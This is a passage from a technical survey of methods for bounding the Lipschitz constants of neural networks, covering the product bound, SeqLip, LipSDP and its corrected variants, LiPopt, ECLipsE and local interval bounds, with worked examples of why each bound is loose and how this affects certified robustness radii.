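Gram iteration is least accurate when all the singular values are equal. With 1,000 equal values, the plain Frobenius norm is about 32 times the spectral norm, but after nine steps the bound is less than 1% too large. The matrix entries soon become too large for a computer to store, so a program has to rescale them at each step and undo the rescaling at the end. If it doesn't undo the rescaling, the result need not be an upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method to other matrix norms. The sequence converges to the spectral norm for all of them, and every step gives an upper bound if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

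In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. The difference in running time is smaller than the difference in step counts, because a Gram step multiplies two matrices and a power iteration step multiplies a matrix by a vector. Gram iteration also needs the whole matrix in memory. For a certificate, the direction of the error matters more than its size, and errors compound across layers. If every factor in a 50-layer product is 1% too small, the product is 39% too small and may no longer bound the network's Lipschitz constant. A later section covers the false certificates that can result.

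Convolutional layers need another method because their matrices are so large. A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, over an image. For a layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the equivalent matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, with 4.3 billion entries. If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), the Fourier transform splits this matrix into one small block for each spatial frequency. In this example there are 1,024 blocks, each 64 by 64, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among them. Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier formula for AlexNet, and Sedghi and co-workers (2019) later computed the singular values of every block. Delattre and colleagues describe that computation as exact but very slow, and instead apply Gram iteration to all the blocks in parallel.

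A kernel with weights (1, −1) shows why the transform is necessary. It subtracts each value in a row from its neighbour, so the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 doubles in size and the spectral norm is 2. Miyato and co-workers (2018) instead reshaped the kernel into a small matrix and took the norm of that matrix, which is √2 for this kernel. This is below the true norm, so it cannot be used as a factor in a certificate.

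Most image networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. A zero-padded convolution gives the same output as a circular one on a slightly larger image with a border of zeros, so the circular norm for the larger image is an upper bound on the zero-padded norm, although it may be a little too high.

### Residual blocks

Many networks contain residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a branch of layers, $h \mapsto h + g(h)$. The usual rule gives such a block the Lipschitz constant $1 + C_g$, where $C_g$ is the constant of the branch. Khromov and Singh derive this value with the triangle inequality, which proves only that it is an upper bound, although they present it as the exact constant. It is exact when some change in the input produces a change in the branch's output that points the same way and is $C_g$ times as large.

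The rule can greatly overestimate the constant when the branch's output changes in the opposite direction to the input. The block $h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ has slope 1 for negative $h$ and slope −1 for positive $h$, so its true constant is 1. The branch has a constant of 2, so the rule gives 1 + 2 = 3. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, test networks made of a many-dimensional version of this block, the convex potential layer, which never increases distances. Applying the rule to ten of these blocks would give a bound of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, for a network whose true constant is at most 1. A useful product bound for such a network therefore requires analysing each block as a whole.

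Even if every branch has a constant of 1, the rule gives a factor of 2 per block, so the 16 blocks in ResNet-50 would contribute a factor of 65,536.

### Layers that do not stretch the same direction

Better layer norms cannot repair the product. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calculated tight constants for the individual layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet and still found a gap between the resulting bound and the stretching it measured. The gap arises in how the layers combine. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is

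$$J(x) = W_K\, D_{K-1}(x)\, W_{K-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1,$$

where $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $k$ that is active at $x$, meaning that its input is positive, and a 0 for every inactive unit. The spectral norm of $J(x)$ equals the product bound only if some direction receives the maximum stretch from every weight matrix in turn and loses nothing to the zeros in between.

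Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a single layer with a typical square weight matrix, because some input activates all of the layer's units at once. The bound becomes loose when a second weight matrix follows.

Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The second layer shrinks the direction that the first stretches most. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes part of the gap in AlexNet and GoogLeNet to this mismatch. As a partial remedy, it suggests replacing the product of separate norms with the norm of the combined linear layers, which is 1 in this example.

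Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a stack of square linear layers that returns its input unchanged, the product bound is tight exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. No layer then has a preferred direction, so the mismatch disappears. For the same reason, designers of 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector.

### Units that are never active together

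ReLUs make the bound loose even when the weight matrices line up perfectly. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

equals $x$ everywhere, so its constant is 1. The weights are (1, −1) both into and out of the two hidden units. Each set of weights has norm √2, and the product is 2. A slope of 2 would require both units to be active, but one is active only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$. Feeding the output into another copy of the same network, and so on for ten copies, still returns $x$, while the product bound rises to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

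The extreme case is a dead unit, which outputs zero for every input. Kuang and colleagues give the example

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product bound from $x$ to $z$ is $1000 \times 1000 = 10^6$. But $y$ is never negative, so the input to the second ReLU is never positive. Therefore $z$ is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

The dead unit in this example is easy to find, but finding one in a deep network can be very hard. Kuang and colleagues construct a unit whose output is multiplied by a million and changes only while the value of the unit before it is between two thresholds. If some input brings the earlier unit into that interval, the network's Lipschitz constant is a million times larger than if none does. A tight bound would therefore have to account for which values the earlier layers can produce, and computing the exact Lipschitz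 constant of a general network is NP-hard.

### Biases that make units cancel

The one-dimensional network of the previous section,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12,$$

has the weights (1, 1) into its hidden units and (1, −1) out of them. Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, while the steepest slope is 1. The two units contribute slopes of opposite sign, 1 and −1, which can cancel but never add up to 2. This is why the product bound halves the certified radius at $x = 3$, from 0.5 to 0.25.

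The bias of −1 in the second unit keeps it inactive until $x = 1$, so the score slopes between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If both biases were 0, the units would cancel everywhere, the score would stay at −0.5, and the true Lipschitz constant would be 0. The product bound would still be 2 because it depends only on the weights.

Kuang and colleagues extend this to $d$ hidden units with alternating signs, where $d$ is even. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half the units activate before the other half, and the slope reaches $d/2$. The product bound is $d$ in both cases, so it is too large by a factor of 2 with alternating biases and by an infinite factor with equal biases.

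A method that uses only the weights gives these two networks the same bound. To be valid, that bound must hold for the worst biases, so in this example it must be at least $d/2$. This limit also applies to the semidefinite methods of the next section, which bound the whole network at once instead of layer by layer.

### Rescaling ReLU units

The product bound can also grow without any change to the function. For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output the same. Doing this to the first hidden unit of the one-dimensional network changes the first-layer weights to (100, 1) and the second-layer weights to (0.01, −1). The product bound rises from 2 to about 100, and the certified radius at $x = 3$ drops from 0.25 to 0.005. Kuang and colleagues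 prove that any ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

Rescaling all the units of a layer by the same factor doesn't change the product, because the increase in one norm cancels the decrease in the next. Only uneven scaling across units changes it, and nothing in training specifically prevents that.

The same freedom to rescale hidden units can make the bound smaller. Kuang and colleagues tried this on an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST to 97% test accuracy. They used an optimiser to search for the scaling that gave the smallest product of spectral norms, and compared the result with ECLipsE, a semidefinite method.

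| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | negligible |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| Semidefinite bound (ECLipsE) | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54% of the reduction that ECLipsE achieved, in about a ninth of the time. For the same margin, rescaling increases the certified radius by 22% and ECLipsE increases it by 50%. Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds nearly vanishes in some other settings, such as for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. The times come from their own implementation of ECLipsE, and a faster solver would make the comparison less favourable to rescaling. All three numbers are upper bounds, so the true constant could be well below 17.88.

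Rescaling removes only the looseness that comes from uneven scales. The bound is still too large when units cancel or are never active together. In the one-dimensional network, for example, the weights already have the best possible scaling, but the product is still twice the true constant.

### How loose the bound is for trained networks

The overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If each layer contributes a factor of 2, the bound is about a thousand times too large after ten layers and about $10^{15}$ times after fifty. Kuang and colleagues cite published overestimates ranging from about $10^2$ (Zhang and co-workers, 2018) to more than $10^{20}$ (Fazlyab and co-workers, 2019). Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated a factor below this range, about 40, for a small convolutional network.

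Measuring how loose the product bound is requires some knowledge of the true Lipschitz constant, which sampling can bound from below. The constant is at least the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any point where the network is differentiable, so it is at least the largest such norm over a set of sampled inputs. Khromov and Singh computed this largest norm for many networks and compared it with the product bound. The true constant lies between the two values.

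The first test used a classifier with only two inputs, so sampling could cover nearly the whole input space. The classifier had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned to separate 45 points in three classes. The largest norm at the training points was 135.8. Sampling a million points over the whole square that contained the data raised this only to 144.2, and a square with sides twice as long gave the same value. The product bound was 389.1, about 2.7 times the densely sampled estimate, so certified radii from the bound would be about 37% of those from the estimate. The steepest points lay near the boundary between classes, and so did training points, which explains why sampling at the training points alone came so close to the dense estimate.

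Khromov and Singh evaluated the Jacobian of ResNet-50 at 200,000 ImageNet training images and found that the product bound exceeded the largest sampled norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. An average factor of 3.5 per layer over fifty layers is enough to reach that size.

Depth also widened the gap in much smaller networks. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers of 64 units on a small one-dimensional dataset. From two hidden layers onwards, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, and the largest sampled norm grew roughly as depth squared. In untrained networks, the bound rose slightly with depth while the sampled norm fell steeply, so part of the looseness comes from stacking layers, regardless of training.

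The true Lipschitz constant could lie anywhere between the two numbers, so the gap of 40 orders of magnitude is only an upper limit on how loose the product bound is. An image for ResNet-50 has 150,528 values, and 200,000 photographs cover almost none of that space. Khromov and Singh therefore looked for steeper points in several ways. For the smaller ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs, which produced norms less than twice as large. On small CIFAR-10 networks, they moved the images with an adversarial attack, and the largest norm rose by at most about 4% and sometimes fell. The attack searched for misclassification rather than steep slopes, so this result is weak evidence that no steeper points exist. But a steep region would have to be more than $10^{30}$ times steeper than anything in the sample to account for most of the gap.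 It is much more plausible that the looseness of the product bound accounts for nearly all of it.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the sampled norm describes a network's behaviour around real data far better than the product bound does. But it takes much more computation. They estimate that evaluating it on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take almost as long as training the network, whereas the product bound needs no images. The sampled norm also cannot replace the product bound in a certificate, because a single steeper point between the samples could make the certified radius too large. The product bound does give a valid certificate, but for an ordinary deep network the certified radius is too small to use.

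## Tighter bounds on the global Lipschitz constant

The product bound treats each layer separately, as if every layer received the direction it stretches most. Tighter methods bound neighbouring layers or the whole network jointly. They need more computation, and a hardness result limits how tight any of them can be.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses networks of the form

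$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x),$$

where the vectors $w_i$ are linearly independent. An active unit adds its $w_i$ to the gradient, and an inactive unit adds nothing. Because the vectors are independent, every set of units is the active set for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the $w_i$. Three units have only 8 subsets, but 100 units have about $10^{30}$. Finding the best subset amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is a known NP-hard problem.

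Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network in polynomial time. Fast upper bounds are still possible, and the exact constant is easy to compute for some networks. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, a program can sort the kinks, compute the slope of each linear piece, and take the largest absolute value. Exact methods also exist for larger networks, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size.

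### Searching over activation masks

In the Jacobian of a ReLU network, $W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$, each diagonal matrix $D_k$ is a mask that switches off the inactive units. A single input determines all the masks at once. Dropping that link and allowing any combination of masks gives an upper bound:

$$L \;\le\; \max_{D_1, \dots, D_{K-1}} \big\| W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 \big\|_2 .$$

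This mask bound never exceeds the product bound, because a mask cannot lengthen a vector. The one-dimensional network from the earlier sections, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12$, has slope $s_1 - s_2$ under a mask $(s_1, s_2)$. Its mask bound is therefore 1, which is the true constant, while its product bound is 2.

Computing the mask bound is also NP-hard, since every mask occurs in the networks of the hardness proof. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, makes the search smaller by treating one hidden layer at a time. It first splits each weight matrix by singular value decomposition into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $W_k = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$. Each hidden layer then takes the square root of the stretch on either side of it, except that the first and last matrices keep their whole stretch. With $\tilde\Sigma_k$ for these shares, the bound is

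$$L \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{D_k} \big\| \tilde\Sigma_{k+1} V_{k+1}^\top D_k\, U_k \tilde\Sigma_k \big\|_2 .$$

A layer with 20 units has about a million masks, so a computer can try them all. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the best mask by gradient ascent. If the search misses the best mask, the result is too small. It may then lie below the true constant, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The error was at most 1% wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check it, but a certificate requires a proof that the bound holds. For very large layers, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further.

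SeqLip tightens the bound most when the top singular directions of neighbouring layers do not align. Scaman and Virmaux analysed the case in which one singular value dominates each matrix and the top directions are random. The best mask then preserves only $1/\pi$ of the stretch at each hidden layer, so the bound for a network with five linear layers shrinks by a factor of $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

The gains were smaller for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, so that a grid search over the inputs could find the steepest slope almost exactly.

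| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, SeqLip's bound is 7.8 times smaller than the product bound but still 144 times larger than the steepest slope. It multiplies one number per hidden layer, so its errors also compound with depth.

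### The semidefinite bound

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which bounds all the layers in a single optimisation problem. It starts from a property of the ReLU. Compare two inputs to the network, and let $a$ be the difference between the two values that enter a given ReLU and $z$ the difference between the two values that leave it. The slope of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so $z$ lies between 0 and $a$, and therefore

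$$z\,(a - z) \ge 0 .$$

For example, if the input to the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, then $a = 3$, $z = 2$ and the product $z(a - z)$ is 2. The product bound uses only the weaker fact that $|z| \le |a|$, which would also allow the output to fall by 3 when the input rises by 3. For an activation function with slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(z - \alpha a)(\beta a - z) \ge 0$.

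Now take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b) + c$, and two inputs that differ by $d$. The biases cancel, so the hidden units receive the difference $a = W_1 d$ and the scores differ by $W_2 z$. LipSDP gives the inequality of each unit $i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and looks for a number $\rho$ such that

$$\|W_2 z\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, z_i (a_i - z_i) \;\le\; \rho\,\|d\|^2 \qquad \text{for all vectors } d \text{ and } z .$$

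In the real network the sum is never negative. Removing it leaves $\|W_2 z\|^2 \le \rho\|d\|^2$, which makes $\sqrt\rho$ a Lipschitz bound. The multipliers turn a difficult question about the possible outputs of ReLUs into a condition on all vectors, which a computer can check. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic expression in $d$ and $z$, and the condition becomes the matrix inequality

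$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & W_2^\top W_2 - 2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n).$$

The condition $M \preceq 0$ means that the matrix $M$ is negative semidefinite, so $v^\top M v \le 0$ for every vector $v$. Both $\rho$ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find. For a deeper network, the sum contains one inequality for every hidden unit in every layer, and the matrix has one block row for the input and one for each hidden layer.

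LipSDP's bound is never looser than the product bound. If every multiplier in a layer equals the squared product of the norms of all later weight matrices, the terms for successive layers cancel and leave a bound no larger than the product. The solver minimizes the bound over all allowed multipliers, so its result is at least as tight.

### The example network by hand

In the one-dimensional network, both hidden units receive the same difference, $a_1 = a_2 = d$, and the score changes by $z_1 - z_2$. With both multipliers equal to 1, the condition is

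$$(z_1 - z_2)^2 + 2z_1(d - z_1) + 2z_2(d - z_2) \le \rho d^2 .$$

Expanding the left-hand side and completing the square gives

$$d^2 - (z_1 + z_2 - d)^2 \;\le\; \rho d^2 .$$

The largest value of the left-hand side is $d^2$, so the condition holds exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, and the Lipschitz bound is 1. No valid bound can be smaller, because the score has slope 1 between 0 and 1. At $x = 3$ the certified radius doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, though the distance to the decision boundary is still 2.5.

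The bound depends on the choice of multipliers. If both equal $\lambda$, the smallest possible $\rho$ is $\lambda$ for every $\lambda \ge 1$. Multipliers of 2 give a bound of $\sqrt2$, and multipliers of 4 give 2, no better than the product. If $\lambda < 1$, no $\rho$ satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side grows without limit when $z_1$ is large and $z_2 = -z_1$. The semidefinite program finds $\lambda = 1$ automatically.

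### Variants of LipSDP and a false theorem

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, so it is faster but less accurate. Its bound also changes when ReLU units are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. Kuang and colleagues note that LipSDP-Neuron compensates for this rescaling.

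LipSDP-Network, supposedly the most accurate version, adds an inequality for every pair of units:

$$(z_i - z_j)\big((a_i - a_j) - (z_i - z_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. Suppose the value entering one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0, so $a_1 = 1.5$ and $z_1 = 0$, while the value entering another rises from 0 to 1, so $a_2 = z_2 = 1$. The left-hand side is then $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$. The slope inequality applies to two points on the graph of one function, so it does not apply to the difference between the changes of two units.

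The error can produce false certificates. In the one-dimensional network, $a_1 = a_2$, so the pair inequality would force $z_1 = z_2$ and the score could never change. LipSDP-Network would then allow $\rho$ arbitrarily close to 0 and certify an unlimited radius at $x = 3$, although the prediction flips at 0.5. Pauli and colleagues' counterexample has the same weights up to sign but uses the smooth activation tanh instead of ReLU. This network approximates a cosine whose steepest slope is about 1, and the faulty condition again allows an arbitrarily small bound.

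Their corrected theorem requires $T$ to be diagonal, which removes the pair inequalities. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already use a diagonal $T$, so they remain valid. Later methods generally use diagonal multipliers too, but the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still takes the multiplier set from the original lemma, so anyone implementing LipSDP from a secondary source should check that $T$ is diagonal.

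### How accurate the semidefinite bound is

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip, and its bounds were close to $\|W_K \cdots W_1\|_2$, the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its activation functions. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower bound on the true constant and conclude that LipSDP's bounds are close to the true constant.

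That conclusion does not follow for ReLU networks. The norm is a lower bound on the true constant if some input activates every unit, but such an input may not exist. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its constant is 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2.

The norm does limit how low the LipSDP bound can go. Setting $z = a$ satisfies every slope inequality, so the bound must also hold for the network with its ReLUs removed. More generally, $z_i = s_i a_i$ satisfies the inequality for any $s_i$ between 0 and 1, so LipSDP cannot go below the mask bound. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ it returns 2, the same as the product bound, because the slope inequalities allow both units to be active at once. Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest value it could have returned, but the gap between that value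 and the true constant remains unknown.

### Polynomial optimisation

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduces LiPopt, a different approach to the mask bound for networks with one output, such as the lead of one class over another. LiPopt treats the slope of each activation function as a variable $s_i$ between 0 and 1, so every entry of the gradient is a polynomial in these variables. Adding one variable for each input turns the norm of the gradient into a single polynomial, and LiPopt searches for an upper bound on its maximum.

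To prove that $\lambda$ is an upper bound on a polynomial $p$, LiPopt writes $\lambda - p$ as a sum of products of the terms $s_i$ and $1 - s_i$ with non-negative weights. Each product is non-negative when the variables lie between 0 and 1, so $p$ cannot exceed $\lambda$. In the one-dimensional network, the slope is $s_1 - s_2$, and

$$1 - (s_1 - s_2) = (1 - s_1) + s_2$$

proves that it is at most 1. A similar identity proves that the slope is at least −1.

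In larger networks, LiPopt fixes the maximum degree of the products and finds their weights and the smallest $\lambda$ by linear programming. The degree must be at least the number of weight matrices. Every degree for which the program has a solution gives a valid bound. Raising the degree never makes the bound worse, and the bounds converge to the mask bound. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the program has about 1.5 million weights at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3.

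Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by taking advantage of sparse connections in convolutional or pruned networks, where each unit depends on only a few units in the previous layer. The reduction is smaller for fully connected networks. Their derivation assumes a differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but Scaman and Virmaux use the same relaxation of the slopes for ReLU networks.

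LiPopt's main advantage is in the ℓ∞ norm, where Latorre and colleagues report smaller bounds than earlier methods gave. LipSDP works in ℓ2, and converting its bound for an MNIST network to ℓ∞ multiplies it by up to $\sqrt{784} = 28$. In the ℓ2 norm, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that LipSDP has given tighter bounds in experiments.

### Splitting the semidefinite problem by layer

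Fazlyab and colleagues measured how long LipSDP took for random networks with one hidden layer, on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden units | One multiplier per unit | One multiplier per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Six times as many units took about 140 times as long, which is close to the cubic growth that *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gives for such programs. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 units. At a cubic rate, solving the program for one such layer would take about three months, even if the matrix fitted into memory.

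Fazlyab and colleagues also computed a bound for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in about 12 minutes. They split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece with LipSDP-Neuron and multiplied the results. Splitting the network brings back part of the looseness of the product bound.

Each slope inequality involves only one layer and the layer before it, so the blocks of the matrix that link more distant layers are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* uses this pattern to replace the large semidefinite constraint with several smaller ones that are equivalent to it, so its bounds are identical to LipSDP's.

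A second approach eliminates the layers one after another. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on their earlier method, ECLipsE, which processes the network from the input to the output. For ReLU networks the elimination starts from $X_0 = I$ and computes

$$X_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\, \Lambda_k W_k X_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ holds the rescaled multipliers of layer $k$. If every $X_k$ is positive definite, then $\|W_K X_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top\|_2^{1/2}$ is a Lipschitz bound. The matrix $X_{k-1}$ carries everything that layer $k$ needs from the earlier layers, including the directions in which they stretch, so much of the information that a product of norms discards survives.

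ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program that involves only neighbouring weight matrices, so its running time grows linearly with depth. The multipliers that suit the next layer may not suit later ones, so the final bound can be larger than LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula, which loosens the bound further. In Kuang and colleagues' MNIST test, ECLipsE took nearly five minutes to produce a bound of 17.88, compared with a product bound of 26.78. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer. The 2025 version, ECLipsE-Gen, allows each unit its own range of slopes, which also makes local bounds possible.

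Ul Abdeen and colleagues split the matrix inequality into an independent condition for each layer, and the best solution of each condition is the squared spectral norm of that layer's weights. The product of these solutions is the squared product bound, so splitting the inequality this far gives no improvement. Any gain over the product bound depends on passing information from one layer to the next.

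Other researchers keep the full inequality but replace the semidefinite solver with gradient-based optimisation, which needs less memory. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, say that semidefinite certificates for control systems containing neural networks also scale poorly, because the constraints typically grow with the total number of units. They combine layer-by-layer Lipschitz estimates with a smaller condition whose size depends only on the last two layers.

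### Blindness to biases

A better solver cannot remove the looseness of the mask bound. LipSDP subtracts two inputs, which cancels the biases, and the masks in SeqLip and LiPopt don't depend on the biases either, so all three bounds must hold for the worst possible biases.

The one-dimensional network can be extended to show how the error grows with width. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + \cdots$$

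with $d$ units in total, where $d$ is even. The slope alternates between 1 and 0, so the true constant is 1. The mask that activates only the positive terms gives a slope of $d/2$, and the semidefinite bound cannot be lower. With 100 units it is at least 50 times too large. Feeding the output through two more copies of the network raises the bound to at least $50^3 = 125{,}000$, while the true constant is still at most 1.

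The overestimate is infinite in the previous section's example, where equal biases make the ReLUs cancel everywhere. Kuang and colleagues prove that the same can happen with tanh units.

For sine units, the cancellation can be complete even when each unit responds at every input. Since $\sin(x + \pi) = -\sin x$,

$$\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi) = 0 .$$

With both biases equal to 0, the same weights would give $2\sin x$, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. A method that ignores biases must therefore return at least 2 even when the biases make the function constant. Kuang and colleagues extend this example to $2d$ units, where the product bound grows in proportion to $d$ and the true Lipschitz constant is still 0.

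These networks are constructed to make the bound loose, and Kuang and colleagues do not show that training produces anything as extreme. But their existence rules out any guarantee that a semidefinite bound is within a fixed factor of the true constant. A tighter bound requires knowing which values can reach each unit, which is easier to establish near a single input than over the whole input space.

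### The effect on certified radii

In Kuang and colleagues' small MNIST network, ECLipsE's bound of 17.88 certifies an image at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 if its margin is at least 3.6, whereas the product bound requires 5.3. ECLipsE therefore also certifies images with margins between the two values, and it takes only minutes because the same global bound applies to every image.

The gain is too small to give useful radii for deeper networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST and used the greedy version of SeqLip to reduce its bound from 4.5 million to 820,000. A margin of 10 would then give a radius of about 0.000009. The steepest slope they found in the same network was 108, which would give a radius of about 0.07. For AlexNet, they reduced the bound from 36 million to 5.45 million, so the same margin would give a radius of about 0.000001. Both reduced bounds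 come from the greedy search, so the radii computed from them are estimates, not certificates.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their global bound for a small convolutional network was about 40 times too large. If so, the exact constant would raise the median certified radius from 0.012 to about 0.48, enough for a certificate at 108/255. Even a median radius of 36/255 would require a bound about twelve times smaller than theirs. ECLipsE reduced the bound on the MNIST network by a factor of 1.5, and SeqLip reduced the bounds on convolutional networks with four to ten layers by factors of 2 to 5.4. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but improvements of this size would still leave most images without a useful certificate.

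Changing the network has a much larger effect than tightening the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues found that two robust training methods produced MNIST networks with lower semidefinite bounds than ordinary training did. Tsuzuku and colleagues' large-margin training method raised the median certified radius to 1.02, about twice what the exact global constant could have certified for the ordinarily trained network.

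## Bounds on the Jacobian near a single input

A local bound can be far below the global one because the inputs to many ReLU units keep the same sign everywhere in a small ball around an image. The slopes of these units are fixed at 0 or 1, so the Jacobian can vary only through the units that switch.

The gain can be large when biases keep units from switching together. Take the alternating network from the discussion of semidefinite bounds, with 100 units:

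$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \cdots - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-99).$$

The function's slope is 0 or 1 everywhere, but any bound that ignores the biases must be at least 50. In a ball of radius 0.4 around $x = 50.5$, no unit switches. The 51 units that start at 0, 1, …, 50 are active and their signs add up to 1, so a local bound of 1 is exact. In a ball of radius 10, twenty units can switch, ten of each sign, and a bound that lets them switch independently must be at least 11. The true constant is still 1, so the looseness comes entirely from the larger number of units whose state is uncertain.

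### From a ball of inputs to a range of Jacobians

Fast-Lip, which Weng and co-workers introduced in 2018, computes a local bound with interval arithmetic. Jordan and Dimakis describe an equivalent procedure that uses one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The forward pass bounds the value that enters each unit. If every value $x_i$ entering a linear layer lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$, then the values leaving it lie within $r'$ of $c'$, where

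$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer.

A unit is always active if its interval is entirely positive, always inactive if its interval is entirely negative, and undecided otherwise. In the Jacobian $W_K D_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$, only the mask entries of undecided units can vary, each between 0 and 1.

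The backward pass starts from the last weight matrix and multiplies by the masks and the remaining weight matrices in turn, keeping an interval for each entry. An active unit leaves its interval $[l, u]$ unchanged, and an inactive one replaces it with 0. An undecided unit may keep the entry or set it to 0, so the interval becomes $[\min(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. Each entry of the matrix $U$ is the largest absolute value in the corresponding final interval, and the norm of $U$ is at least the norm of every Jacobian in the ball.

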